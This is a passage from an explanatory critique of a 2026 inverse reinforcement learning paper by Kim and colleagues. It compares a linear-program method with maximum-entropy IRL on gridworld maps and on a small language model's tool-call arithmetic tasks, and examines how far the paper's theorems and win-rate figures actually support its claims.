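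Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The comparison was with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats demonstrators as noisy maximizers and fits one reward to all the data. The score is the amount by which the truly optimal policy falls short of the best possible under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
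|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Linear program | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Linear program | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more informative. At any portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past, so a method that fits the pooled data treats walking past as normal. The linear program limits only how much each demonstrator may lose in total, so it can still reward the one who enters. It also uses information that the maximum-entropy method doesn't, because its objective includes a baseline policy known to be worse than the demonstrators' policies.

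According to Kim and colleagues, their second recovery theorem predicts the result in the second case. The theorem does predict the direction of the effect, but it can't account for its size. As the previous section explained, the theorem's condition fails for a reward placed entirely on an action that the optimal policy never uses. Here such an action is trying to enter a portal in an ordinary cell, which leaves the agent where it is. If the cell is near the middle of the grid, an agent that walks there and repeats the action earns about 0.6, so the theorem applies only to errors at least that large, and the measured error was 0.043.

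The first theorem doesn't explain the result of 0.002 either. The researchers set every demonstrator's bound ε to 0.1, so the theorem can't guarantee an error below 0.1. Both theorems concern the worst reward in the feasible set, whereas the experiment measured only the reward that the selection rule picked. That reward evidently worked well on these maps, but others in the set could be much worse. Because every demonstrator had the same bound, from the beginner to the one with full knowledge, the experiment also gives little guidance about what happens when the declared bounds are wrong.

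### A network trained on penalties

The last experiment in the 2026 paper uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each task is an arithmetic question that takes one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five simulated demonstrators knows one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the others.

Here nobody solves a linear program. The possible texts are far too many to list, so Kim and colleagues train the network to output an advantage A for each step, which is the negative of the Bellman slack, and turn the constraints into penalties:

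```
minimize  − [demonstrators' average total of A − baseline's total of A]
          + average over demonstrators of max(0, shortfall − ε)²
          + average over recorded steps of max(0, A)²
```

A squared penalty is close to zero for small violations of a constraint, so the optimum usually violates the constraint slightly. For example, a linear program that maximizes x subject to x ≤ 0.1 returns 0.1, but minimizing −x + max(0, x − 0.1)² gives 0.6. The training also checks only recorded steps and may stop short of the optimum. It always returns some network, so it can't show that no suitable reward exists. For these reasons, none of the exact results from the earlier sections apply here.

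The researchers trained the network on 2,000 tasks and tested it on 200 new ones. For each new task, they compared the network's score for the correct answer with its score for a copy containing one wrong tool name. Over 10 runs, the win rate, which is the share of tasks on which the correct answer scored higher, averaged 0.702 for the penalty method and 0.323 for maximum entropy. The penalty method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five.

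Kim and colleagues attribute the low maximum-entropy figure to the method fitting pooled data from poor demonstrators, but this can't be the whole explanation. When all five demonstrators are included, one names the correct tool for the first call and none names a wrong one, so a model that matched those frequencies would prefer the correct answer there. Kim and colleagues also compare 0.323 with a win rate of 0.5 for a constant reward. Their formula counts only strict wins, so a constant reward would score 0, while random scores would give 0.5.

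Even with every tool demonstrated, the penalty method ranked a flawed answer at least as high as the correct one on about a quarter of the tasks. The researchers chose the win rate, which compares two prepared answers, partly to avoid then having to train a policy on the learned reward. An agent that optimized this reward could search all possible answers for one that scores too high, and the win rate doesn't measure how often it would find one.
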